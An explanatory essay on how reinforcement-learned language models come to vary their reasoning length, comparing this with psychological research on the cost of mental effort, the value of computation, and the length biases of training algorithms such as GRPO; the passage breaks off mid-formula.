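# How language models learn how long to reason, and whether this resembles the human cost of mental effort

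## Mental effort in people and reasoning length in models

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. These steps are called the reasoning trace. The same model may write a few lines for a simple sum and thousands of words for a competition problem. Reasoning length, the number of tokens (word pieces) in the trace, is the usual measure of a model's effort.

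Psychologists have found that people use mental effort sparingly. They tend to avoid it when nothing depends on the result and put in more when the outcome matters to them. A model's reasoning length might depend on the stakes in a similar way, or the model might only have a habit of writing more when a problem looks a certain way. The answer bears on the idea that a system's goals are separable from its competence, so that a designer could change the goals and keep the competence.

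### How written steps give a model more computation

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens and produces one more token. The new token joins the end of the sequence, the model runs again on the longer sequence, and so on until the answer is complete. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's question, $M$ is one run of the model and $\oplus$ means "attach to the end". No other information passes from one run to the next. They compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board each time. Such a person could still solve a long problem, by writing down intermediate results and picking them up again.

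A reasoning trace matters because a single run of the model can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps. A transformer, the design behind essentially all large language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the whole text in parallel. Suppose someone swaps pairs among five cups a hundred times and asks where each cup ended up. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the last one, so the obvious method is to go through them in order. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, argue that without a trace, the number of layers caps how many consecutive steps a transformer can carry out, while a trace of $T$ tokens raises the cap to $T$.

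They also trained transformers on four tasks to test this. Modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form. The other three tasks appear to need serial work: composing permutations (the cup problem), repeated squaring, and evaluating a circuit of logic gates. Without a trace, the transformers needed a great many layers for these tasks or failed, but with a trace they succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

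Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a reasoning trace adds little power if its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if the number grows in proportion to the length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the known results. Without a trace, essentially all the results confine transformers to TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems. With a number of steps polynomial in the input's length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which theorists believe to be a much larger class. These theorems explain why a longer trace can help, but they concern what some setting of a model's weights could compute, and training may not find that setting.

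Reasoning length is still a crude measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a long answer is not necessarily well reasoned, and that what matters is whether the intermediate steps lead to success. The trace is also an unreliable account of how the model reached its answer. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which traces left out factors that had influenced the answer, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant traces still answered accurately. Counting tokens avoids this problem because the count does not depend on what the words mean. It roughly measures how much computation the model did, but not how much of that computation helped.

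### Rewarding correct answers

Models learn how long to reason during training. The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes. The model receives a question and writes several solutions $a_1, \ldots, a_G$. A checking program $V$ gives each solution a score $r_i = V(a_i)$, which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then updates the model's weights to make solutions similar to the correct ones more likely and those similar to the wrong ones less likely. The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers.

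DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a simple format that put the reasoning before the answer. They did not constrain the content of the reasoning or directly reward length. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its average response grew steadily longer. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, writes fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, though Guo and colleagues still saw it reason longer than necessary on some easy questions.

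So far this looks a little like a person budgeting effort. But R1-Zero's reward included no penalty for tokens, so a correct answer earned the same reward whether the trace was short or very long. If a model trained this way acts as though longer reasoning were penalized, something other than an explicit penalty must have caused that behavior.

### What psychologists mean by an effort cost

An effort cost is the value that an agent gives up, or acts as if it gives up, by thinking harder or longer. The idea grew out of work on physical exertion. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull stated a "law of less work", under which an animal gradually learns to take the less laborious of two actions that bring the same reward equally often. Psychologists and economists long assumed that the law also applies to thinking. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) could find no direct test of this assumption,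 so they designed one in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*.

In one experiment, 43 people each chose between two decks of cards 500 times. Each time, the top card of the chosen deck revealed a coloured digit. If the digit was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The experimenters did not tell them that the colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time in one deck and only 10% of the time in the other. The second deck therefore made people switch rules more often, which takes mental control and slowed them down. Neither deck paid better, but people chose the easier deck on 68% of trials on average, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

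Kool and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for the preference for the easy deck. Participants believed the session would last an hour whatever they chose, so they had no reason to think the easy deck would let them finish early. Fourteen participants made errors at a higher rate on the easy deck but still chose it 80% of the time, which counts against a simple wish to avoid mistakes. Twelve who denied noticing any difference in how often the decks switched, even after being told about it, chose the easy deck 71% of the time. The effect also appears in a much larger sample. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, about 800 people made the same kinds of number judgement and chose the low-demand option 65% of the time.

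Kool and colleagues argue that people who do crosswords for fun are like weight lifters, in that the effort still counts against the activity but other rewards outweigh it. They say the theory can still be refuted because it predicts that people will avoid effort when those other rewards are small or equal, as the card task was meant to ensure. However, in the first experiments of *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, where the two levels of demand were close together, participants were indifferent overall, and some preferred the harder option.

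Experimenters can also put a price on effort. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) had people practise a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and they must spot any letter that matches the one $N$ places back. Each person then chose between $2.00 for repeating a harder version and a smaller sum for repeating the easiest, the one-back. The experimenters adjusted the smaller sum until the person had no preference. On average, young adults were indifferent between $2.00 for the four-back version and about $0.98 for the one-back. They would in effect give up $1.02 to avoid the harder version, even though their pay depended on maintaining their effort, not on their score.

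If people weigh mental effort against its benefits, they should exert more of it for a larger reward. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested this with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word while ignoring what the word spells. A cue before each trial showed whether the reward was $0.10 or $1.00, and whether it would depend on performance or chance. People gave correct answers faster when the reward was larger, by roughly 10 milliseconds in a study of 21 people and 5 milliseconds in a study of 44, without losing accuracy. These differences are small, but a third study with four levels of reward found the same pattern. People were also faster when the reward depended on their performance.

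Frömer and colleagues explain this with a theory called the expected value of control, in which a person chooses the level of effort whose expected benefit exceeds its cost by the most. The benefit depends on the size of the reward and on whether effort can help secure it. The theory also explains why people try harder as a task gets more difficult, then start to give up once extra effort stops helping. Similarly, the value of computation for a single step of thought is the expected improvement in the outcome minus the cost of the step.

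More mental effort does not always improve performance. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* discusses Camerer and Hogarth's review of experiments on financial incentives, which included judgement tasks where pay seemed to make people deliberate more without making them more accurate. A test of effort in models therefore has to record reasoning length and accuracy separately.

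### Why this matters for goals and competence

Westbrook and colleagues point out that a person's test score depends on both their ability and how hard they were willing to try, which makes ability hard to measure. In their study, older adults would give up about $1.60 of the $2.00 to avoid the four-back task, while young adults would give up $1.02. Older adults would still give up more to avoid effort after the analysis accounted for their weaker performance. An older person's low score on a memory test may therefore partly reflect less willingness to try.

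Competence, in the strict sense, is what a system can do at full effort, which may be more than it does on a given occasion. A system is retargetable if changing only its goal leaves it just as competent at pursuing the new one. For example, a satellite navigator can find a route to the dentist as well as it can find one to the beach.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives "retargetable" a formal and weaker meaning. A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a description of what to aim for, and is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if some change in the parameter switches its choice from A to B. For example, a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A on a 1 and B on anything else is retargetable, while a "stubborn" rule that always picks A is not. The definition requires only that the choice can change, not that the system pursues B as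 skilfully as it pursued A.

An effort cost would be a problem for the stronger meaning. If a model reasons at length for some goals and only briefly for others, then giving it a new goal changes how well it works as well as what it works towards. Its competence might still be intact, in the sense that it would reason at length again if pushed hard enough, but nobody could infer this from its ordinary performance. If reasoning length depends only on the problem, the comparison with the navigator is more accurate.

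### What would count as an effort cost in a model

Five behaviours would suggest that a model treats reasoning as people treat mental effort:

1. It reasons longer on harder problems.
2. It reasons longer when the stakes rise and the problem stays the same, as Frömer's participants worked faster for a dollar than for ten cents.
3. It reasons less on one task when other tasks compete for the same limited supply of tokens.
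4. It quits when further progress is unlikely, and keeps going when a solution is within reach.
5. It avoids laborious tasks when an easier one pays as well, which is the card experiment over again.

The five are not equally good evidence of a cost of effort. Long division takes more steps on longer numbers, and nobody supposes that it involves a cost of effort, so longer traces on harder problems prove little by themselves. The finding that trace length tracks human reaction times also calls for caution. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) notes that researchers dispute whether the match reflects the structure of the computation or mere wordiness. Sensitivity to stakes and avoidance of tedious work would be better evidence, because the amount of thought would then depend on something other than what the problem needs. The sections below compare each of the five with experiments on models.

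These tests don't require claiming that a model feels effort, and the human evidence doesn't depend on feeling either. The twelve card players who noticed no difference between the decks still avoided the harder one, and Westbrook and colleagues inferred the cost of effort from choices about money. Those choices predicted how much people said they enjoy demanding thought in daily life, but their ratings of how taxing the memory task had been did not.

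## When another step of thought is worth its cost

The card players who preferred the easy deck acted as if mental effort were something to avoid, but their preference doesn't show how much thinking they should have done. Computer scientists worked out how much a game-playing program should think, and psychologists later adapted that answer for people. Researchers now apply it to language models too.

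### The value of computation

On each turn, a chess program decides which lines of play to examine and then which move to play. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits Matheson and I. J. Good, who wrote independently in 1968, with treating the choice of what to examine as an economic decision. Good later named the ideal "type II rationality", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*).

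Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into working programs in the late 1980s. Their central quantity is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) fully defines it as including the benefits and costs of doing a computation and then continuing in the best way. Stopping has zero value, so an agent should stop once no available computation has a positive value.

It follows that thinking is worth nothing if it can't change what the agent does. A chess player with only one legal move gains nothing on that turn by studying it.

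The words "continuing in the best way" matter because a step of thought may be useful only in combination with later steps. Suppose a player favours one move, and it would take two separate discoveries to make another look better. Neither discovery alone would change the choice, so each looks worthless by itself, yet together they might win the game. Hay and colleagues proved that an agent that looks only one computation ahead never keeps thinking when the optimal agent would stop, but they note that it often stops far too early.

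They also proved that the optimal number of computations is, on average, at most the value of perfect information (the expected gain from learning everything relevant) divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information would add 0.5 to the expected payoff and each computation costs 0.001, the average can't exceed 500. Doubling every payoff doubles the limit. A particular decision can still take more computations than this, because the evidence may keep returning to an even balance.

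Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, tested a program of this kind on the board game Othello. The program repeatedly takes the search step with the highest expected benefit, minus a penalty for the time it uses. When no step's expected benefit exceeds its penalty, the program plays the best move found. It won six of eight games, a small sample, against a standard program searching to depth six, and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Both programs scored positions in the same way. Russell set the time penalty separately, adjusting it until the new program played at least as well as the standard one.

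### Applying the idea to people

The expected value of control, which Frömer and colleagues used to explain their Stroop results, applies similar reasoning to mental effort. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, write it as

$$\mathrm{EVC}(\text{signal}, \text{state}) = \sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{signal}, \text{state}) \times \mathrm{Value}(\text{outcome}_i) - \mathrm{Cost}(\text{signal})$$

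The "signal" is a way of directing one's own thinking, and it has an identity, such as "name the colour, don't read the word", and an intensity. The "state" is the person's situation, including how hard the task is and how motivated they are. The outcomes might be a correct answer and an error, and the value of each includes the later opportunities it opens up. The cost rises with the signal's intensity.

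Suppose a person has an 80% chance of answering correctly with weak control and a 95% chance with strong control. If a correct answer pays $1.00, strong control raises the expected payment by 15 cents, but if it pays $0.10, the gain is only 1.5 cents. If the extra effort costs the person the equivalent of 5 cents, it is worth making only when the reward is $1.00.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, extend this from the intensity of effort to whole strategies for thinking. Slightly simplified, the best strategy $h^*$ is

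$$h^* = \arg\max_h \left\{ \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)] \right\}$$

where $u$ is the usefulness of the result, $t_h$ is the time the strategy takes, $\rho$ is the mental resources it ties up and $\lambda$ is the price of those resources. The best strategy is often a crude one. Someone who wants to win at least $5 from one of seven gambles may take the second without looking at the other five, because it pays at least $5.50 whatever happens.

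Working out how much to think also takes thought, and Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. They therefore look for the best program, given the machine it runs on and the range of situations it will meet, rather than the best deliberation on each occasion. Lieder and Griffiths similarly argue that people never have to solve the equation themselves, because evolution and learning have already supplied simple rules that roughly solve it. Training could give a language model similar rules, particularly if the reward takes the value of computation into account.

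I think a more serious worry is that a researcher who is free to choose the cost can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

Lieder and Griffiths' procedure lets researchers revise the assumed limits on the mind when a prediction fails. They present it as a way of generating models, not a standard for grading people, and say it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal. Some results don't fit the theory well. When people earn points for quick, accurate judgements about whether more dots are moving left or right, they gather more evidence than the amount that would earn them the most points. The theory is easier to test when researchers measure the cost of thinking separately from the behaviour they want to explain.

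### A worked example

Suppose a solver's chance of having the right answer after $n$ tokens is $1 - e^{-n/k}$. The number $k$ represents difficulty: the chance of success is 63% after $k$ tokens and 86% after $2k$. A right answer is worth $V$ and each token costs $c$. The solver can't tell when it has found the right answer, so it chooses a length in advance. Its expected payoff is

$$V(1 - e^{-n/k}) - cn$$

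One more token adds about $(V/k)e^{-n/k}$ to the expected prize, and this amount shrinks as the trace grows. The solver should stop when it has fallen to $c$, which gives a best length of

$$n^* = k \ln\frac{V}{ck}$$

If $ck$ is as large as $V$ or larger, even the first token isn't worth its cost, and the best length is zero. With $c = 0.0001$, the results are:

| Difficulty $k$ | Best length, $V=1$ | Chance of success | Best length, $V=10$ | Chance of success |
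|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 90% | 4,600 | 99% |
| 4,000 | 3,700 | 60% | 12,900 | 96% |
| 8,000 | 1,800 | 20% | 20,200 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 23,000 | 90% |

With a prize of 1, the best length rises with difficulty until $k$ is about 3,700, then falls to zero. A short trace can therefore mean that a problem is easy or that it is too hard to be worth attempting. A researcher who expects traces to keep getting longer as problems get harder would wrongly fault a solver that gives up for good reason.

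A larger prize can make a problem worth attempting. At $k = 10{,}000$, the solver shouldn't attempt the problem for a prize of 1, but for a prize of 10 it should spend about 23,000 tokens, which gives it a 90% chance of success. Once a problem is worth attempting, a tenfold increase in the prize adds about $2.3k$ tokens, so the prize affects length most on hard problems. Cutting the cost per token tenfold has exactly the same effect on length, so we can't tell from length alone whether a solver cares more about the prize or finds thinking less costly.

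In psychology, Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory makes a similar prediction. As *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* explains, effort should rise with difficulty while success is possible and worth the trouble, then drop sharply once it is not. *Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on effort during a working-memory task* cites experiments by Richter and colleagues that found this pattern. The two theories differ about stakes. In the worked example a larger prize lengthens every attempt, whereas in Brehm's theory the importance of success mainly sets the most effort people will make. It affects effort directly only when they don't know how hard the task is, so raising the stakes on a plainly easy task should change effort little.

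The smooth curve in the example is also too simple for real models. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, sampled many answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and grouped them by length. Short answers to hard problems consistently failed, but accuracy rose sharply past a threshold length, after which extra length helped less and less or even hurt. This doesn't prove that length caused the success, since long and short answers may differ in other ways. But if there is such a threshold, a solver that looks only one token ahead would never start, because the first token brings no visible gain.

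A threshold also makes giving up more abrupt. In the problem with $k = 4{,}000$ and a prize of 1, if the first 2,300 tokens contribute nothing, the best total length is nearly 6,000 tokens. If the first 2,400 contribute nothing, the best length is zero, because the expected prize no longer justifies the tokens an attempt would use.

### Where the cost comes from

The example treats $c$ as a fee, but it is often an opportunity cost. In a three-hour exam, the opportunity cost of a minute spent on the first question is the marks that minute could have earned on another. Opportunity cost is central to Lieder and Griffiths's account, in which time and mental resources spent on one decision are no longer available for later ones.

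Wan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a fixed supply of tokens shared among many problems. At the best allocation, the last token spent on each attempted problem brings the same gain. They call this gain the shadow price, which is how much the total gain would rise if the budget grew by one token. A problem whose likely gains never justify that price gets no tokens.

Suppose, using the earlier formula, that a solver has about 6,000 tokens to divide between two problems, each worth 1, with $k = 1{,}000$ and $k = 4{,}000$. The best split is 2,300 for the easier problem and 3,700 for the harder one, the same as if each token cost 0.0001. If the budget for the same problems falls to 3,000, the shadow price rises to about 0.00018, and the split becomes 1,700 and 1,300. Below about 1,400 tokens, the harder problem gets nothing.

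### Time on the chess clock

Online chess can be used to test these ideas in people, because players have a limited amount of time for the whole game and lose if it runs out. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12.49 million games (519 million moves) from the website Lichess.

The researchers used Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any grandmaster, to estimate how much a player could gain by thinking in each position. They compared the move it chose after a very shallow search with the best move it found in a deep one, and measured the difference in the chance of winning. Thinking had no benefit if both searches gave the same move, and a large benefit if the shallow search's move allowed a forced checkmate.

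Under all eleven sets of time rules, players thought longer when the benefit of thinking was larger. As the benefit rose from zero to 40 percentage points in the chance of winning, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit, though Russek and colleagues call this difference modest.

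A player can't know in advance what further thought will reveal, so the researchers also estimated the benefit that someone uncertain about each move should expect. This estimate predicted thinking time better. Players sensibly spent longer on uncertain positions, even when their first choice would have proved correct.

The study is unusual in also measuring the cost of thinking. Russek and colleagues used game results, rather than thinking times, to calculate how much a player's chance of winning fell as the clock ran down. This loss grew faster than in proportion to the time spent, and it depended on how much time remained. People thought longer when the benefit was larger, but each further increase in benefit added less thinking time, as expected if they were responding to this loss.

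The match isn't perfect. Given the measured costs, players should speed up steadily as their time runs out, but they were slowest midway through their time and faster at the start and end. Russek and colleagues suggest that memorised openings may explain part of this. They also acknowledge that people generally take longer over difficult choices, which could produce some of the same pattern without any weighing of costs, although it would not easily explain the effects of the time rules. The study varied how much thinking could improve a move, not how much the player cared about winning, so it supports the value of computation as a description of how people ration time but doesn't test the effect of stakes.

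### What stakes can reveal about goals

Reasoning longer when more is at stake doesn't show that a model's competence depends on its goals, because a system whose goals are fully separable from its competence would do the same. Suppose someone multiplied every payoff in Russell's Othello program by ten and left the penalty for time unchanged. Each search step would then have ten times the expected benefit, so the program would search for longer. Its methods of searching and judging positions would stay the same, so the longer search would not be evidence that its skill at Othello depended on what it was playing for.

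In the worked example, the goal sets the prize $V$, and competence is the curve that links tokens to success. If an agent is separable, changing its goal may change how many tokens it uses but doesn't change the curve. If the curve changes with the goal, competence and goals are entangled. Suppose a model has to solve the same problems with exactly 2,000 tokens each, first in service of one goal and then another. If it solves 86% for the first goal and 63% for the second, reasoning length can't explain the gap. A difference in accuracy at equal length is therefore stronger evidence of entanglement than a difference in length.

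The experimenter has to fix both the length and the problems. Comparing traces of equal length from different problems would be misleading, because a solver chooses its length to suit the problem. With a prize of 1, the solver in the example uses 2,300 tokens on a problem with $k = 1{,}000$ and succeeds 90% of the time. With a prize of 10, it uses the same number of tokens on a much easier problem, with $k$ of about 420, and succeeds more than 99% of the time. Its accuracy at that length rises even though its competence hasn't changed.

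Even a careful comparison leaves room for another explanation, because effort can vary in intensity as well as duration. Frömer's participants answered faster for a larger reward without becoming less accurate, so they must have worked more intensely. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, which leaves it less room to vary its intensity, but it could still use its tokens to check its work or waste them on padding. A separable agent might do either, depending on the prize. Researchers could test this by raising the stakes for the goal on which the model did worse. If its accuracy at the same length then caught up, effort would be the more likely explanation. If the gap remained however high the stakes, the case for entanglement would be much stronger.

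## How training teaches a model how long to reason

Russell's Othello program subtracts a penalty for time from the expected benefit at every search step. Language models are not programmed to do this subtraction. At each point in a trace, the model can produce either another token of reasoning or a marker that ends the reasoning, and training sets the probability of each. Several pressures in training affect that probability, but only some of them penalize the model for using more tokens.

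### Networks that learn when to stop

Most neural networks do the same amount of computation on every input of a given size, however hard it is. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) introduced a method that lets recurrent networks, which process an input by repeatedly updating an internal state, vary the number of updates. After each update, an extra output called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it stops after the third update. Its answer is an average of the three intermediate answers, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The last weight is 0.5 instead of 0.6 so that the weights add up to 1.

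Without some limit, Graves notes, the network tends to keep computing for as long as possible, because this postpones making a prediction and risking an error. Graves therefore added a "ponder cost" to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a single input,

$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \tau(N + R)$$

where $N$ is the number of updates, $R$ is the last weight and $\tau$ is the price of computation. In the example, the ponder cost adds $3.5\tau$. The loss includes $R$ because $N$ only changes in whole steps, and training needs a quantity that varies smoothly.

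In one test, the network received 64 numbers at once and had to determine whether the count of ones was odd. Without the halting unit, its error rate was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the halting unit and a $\tau$ of 0.03 or less, the average error rate fell below 5%. The results depended heavily on $\tau$, which Graves had to choose by trying many values.

Training lowers whatever the loss measures, which may not be the amount of computation. In a variant that penalized the expected number of updates, Graves's networks kept that number small by putting most of the halting probability on the first update. They then continued computing and made the later answers so large that those answers dominated the weighted average.

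In *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021), the network stops after each step with a probability that it learns. The loss penalises it for straying from a preset distribution of stopping times, whose average the researchers choose, rather than for each step it takes. When they set the average to 10 steps, the network still settled on about three. They also trained it on counting problems with up to 48 relevant digits and tested it on problems with 49 to 96. It increased its computation to five steps and was almost always right, while Graves's method did no better than chance. Mixture-of-Depths, a later design for transformers, fixes the total computation in advance and learns which tokens each layer should process.

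### A planner that worked against the clock

Computation can reduce the reward a model earns even if the loss has no penalty for it. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) trained a small recurrent network to find its way through mazes on a four-by-four grid. The network had 20 seconds in each maze and earned a reward every time it reached a hidden goal, after which it restarted from a random place. At any point it could move one square, which took 400 milliseconds, or simulate up to eight moves ahead, which took 120 milliseconds. Simulating gave it no new facts about the maze, and the only drawback was that it left less time for collecting rewards.

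The researchers gave the network no rule for when to simulate. After eight million practice mazes, it simulated on about 30% of occasions, more often at the start of a journey and far from the goal. It collected fewer rewards when the researchers blocked the simulations. It also did worse when they kept the number of simulations the same but shuffled their timing, so it had learned when simulating was useful.

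Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to 94 people. Like the network, they thought longer at the start of a journey and far from the goal. Across individual decisions, human thinking time correlated at 0.19 with the network's probability of simulating in the same situation. It correlated more strongly with distance to the goal, at 0.27, and controlling for distance reduced the correlation with the network to 0.07. So the resemblance is weak, and much of it comes from both people and the network planning more when they had further to go.

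### When only correct answers earn a reward

Training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero included no ponder cost or time limit. The only limit in this kind of training is the maximum response length, since a model that reaches it before answering earns no accuracy reward.

Some designers add a penalty just before the maximum. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, let their text models write up to 32,768 tokens and used

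$$R_{\text{overlong}} = \min\left\{0,\ \frac{28{,}672 - |y|}{4{,}096} \times 0.3\right\}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response. The first 28,672 tokens are free. The penalty then grows steadily to 0.3 at the maximum, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

When computation isn't penalized, Graves's networks could put off errors by computing for longer, but a language model gets no reward until it answers. Training shifts the model toward longer or shorter reasoning traces, depending on which are more often correct, so the choice of training problems can change how long it reasons. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a model that handles both text and images on a mixed set of science and chart problems, and found that its responses became much shorter. When they added mathematics problems that need more complex reasoning, the responses grew longer.

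Reinforcement learning also builds on habits the model already has. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero. The base model already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha" and went back over its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but its responses with self-checking were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

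The finished DeepSeek-R1 also learned by imitation. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained it to reproduce about 600,000 examples with reasoning and 200,000 without, then applied a final round of reinforcement learning. Those examples may partly explain why its traces are shorter on simple tasks.

### How the loss can favour long wrong answers

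Two models trained with the same reward can still learn different lengths, because the training algorithm determines how strongly each answer affects the model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and gives answer $i$ an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When some answers are right and others wrong, the right ones have positive advantages and the wrong ones negative. GRPO then divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the answer, $|o_i|$, so that roughly

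$$\text{push on each token} = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

A positive push makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, two right and two wrong, so each right answer has an advantage of $+1$ and each wrong one has $-1$. One wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and the other has 4,000. Each token of the short answer gets a push of $-0.001$, and each token of the long one gets $-0.00025$. Training therefore discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly. If the right answers also have 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, training encourages each token of the short one four times as strongly as each token of the long one.

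Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that dividing by an answer's length teaches models to write short correct answers and long incorrect ones. They suggest this may explain some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, which many people had taken as a sign of more advanced reasoning. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead, so the tokens in a longer answer no longer get smaller updates. It also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

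Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two algorithms, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under both, responses grew as the model earned more reward, so the bias can't explain all of the growth. But under GRPO, responses kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on test problems, while accuracy stayed about the same. They also found the same division in five widely used open-source versions of PPO, an older algorithm whose mathematical definition doesn't include it.

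*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this explanation is incomplete because a longer answer also adds more terms to the sum that GRPO divides. It still concludes, through a different derivation, that GRPO favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds experimental evidence. Models that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote more than models that learned only from right ones, and disproportionately long wrong answers accounted for the difference.

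*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model's wrong answers were longer than its right ones after training with GRPO. This is weaker evidence of bias in the algorithm, because hard problems need longer traces and also produce more errors, so the same pattern could appear without any bias.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. Liu, Yin and colleagues think it has little effect in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. They find a larger effect in GSPO, a successor that keeps the division but discards more of the wrong answers. The right answers then dominate training, and because the division favours short ones among them, responses shrink. When only the algorithm differed, the same model's responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. Cancelling the division in GSPO made responses grow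 again and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by up to 6.9%.

This is one possible explanation for how a model could act as though tokens were penalised when its reward includes no such penalty. Among right answers, the division favours shorter ones, much as a small penalty per token would. Liu, Yin and colleagues also argue that the division shortens responses when accuracy is high and lengthens them when accuracy is low. If so, a model could learn to write more on hard problems partly because of a detail in its training algorithm.

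### Charging for tokens

Developers can also include length in the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each question, varying the target between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of tokens the model wrote and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. The penalty applies in both directions, so a model that solves the problem in half the target length loses reward for finishing early. This teaches it to hit a number, but it doesn't teach it to economise.

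A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it uses exactly the maximum and 0.8 if it uses 1,000 tokens fewer. It earns the full reward if it saves about 1,670 tokens, and nothing if it goes over by that many. Wrong answers always earn zero. Within that range, each token has a price of 0.0003, provided the answer is right.

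Both versions started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. L1's average length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems, the only kind it was trained on here, and the error was 20% to 40% on other kinds. L1-Max was as accurate as a comparable model trained without length instructions, and often used as little as half the tokens of the exact-length version.

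Without such training, a request for a particular length may have little effect. Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 problems from the 2024 AIME and told it to keep to budgets ranging from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. It used about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lengthened its responses by about 20%, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added another 5%. Accuracy did not correlate with the budget. The researchers consider R1's failure to keep to the budgets unsurprising, since its reward did not depend on doing so.

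They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target. The reward was

$$R' = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correctness}} + \lambda R_{\text{length}}$$

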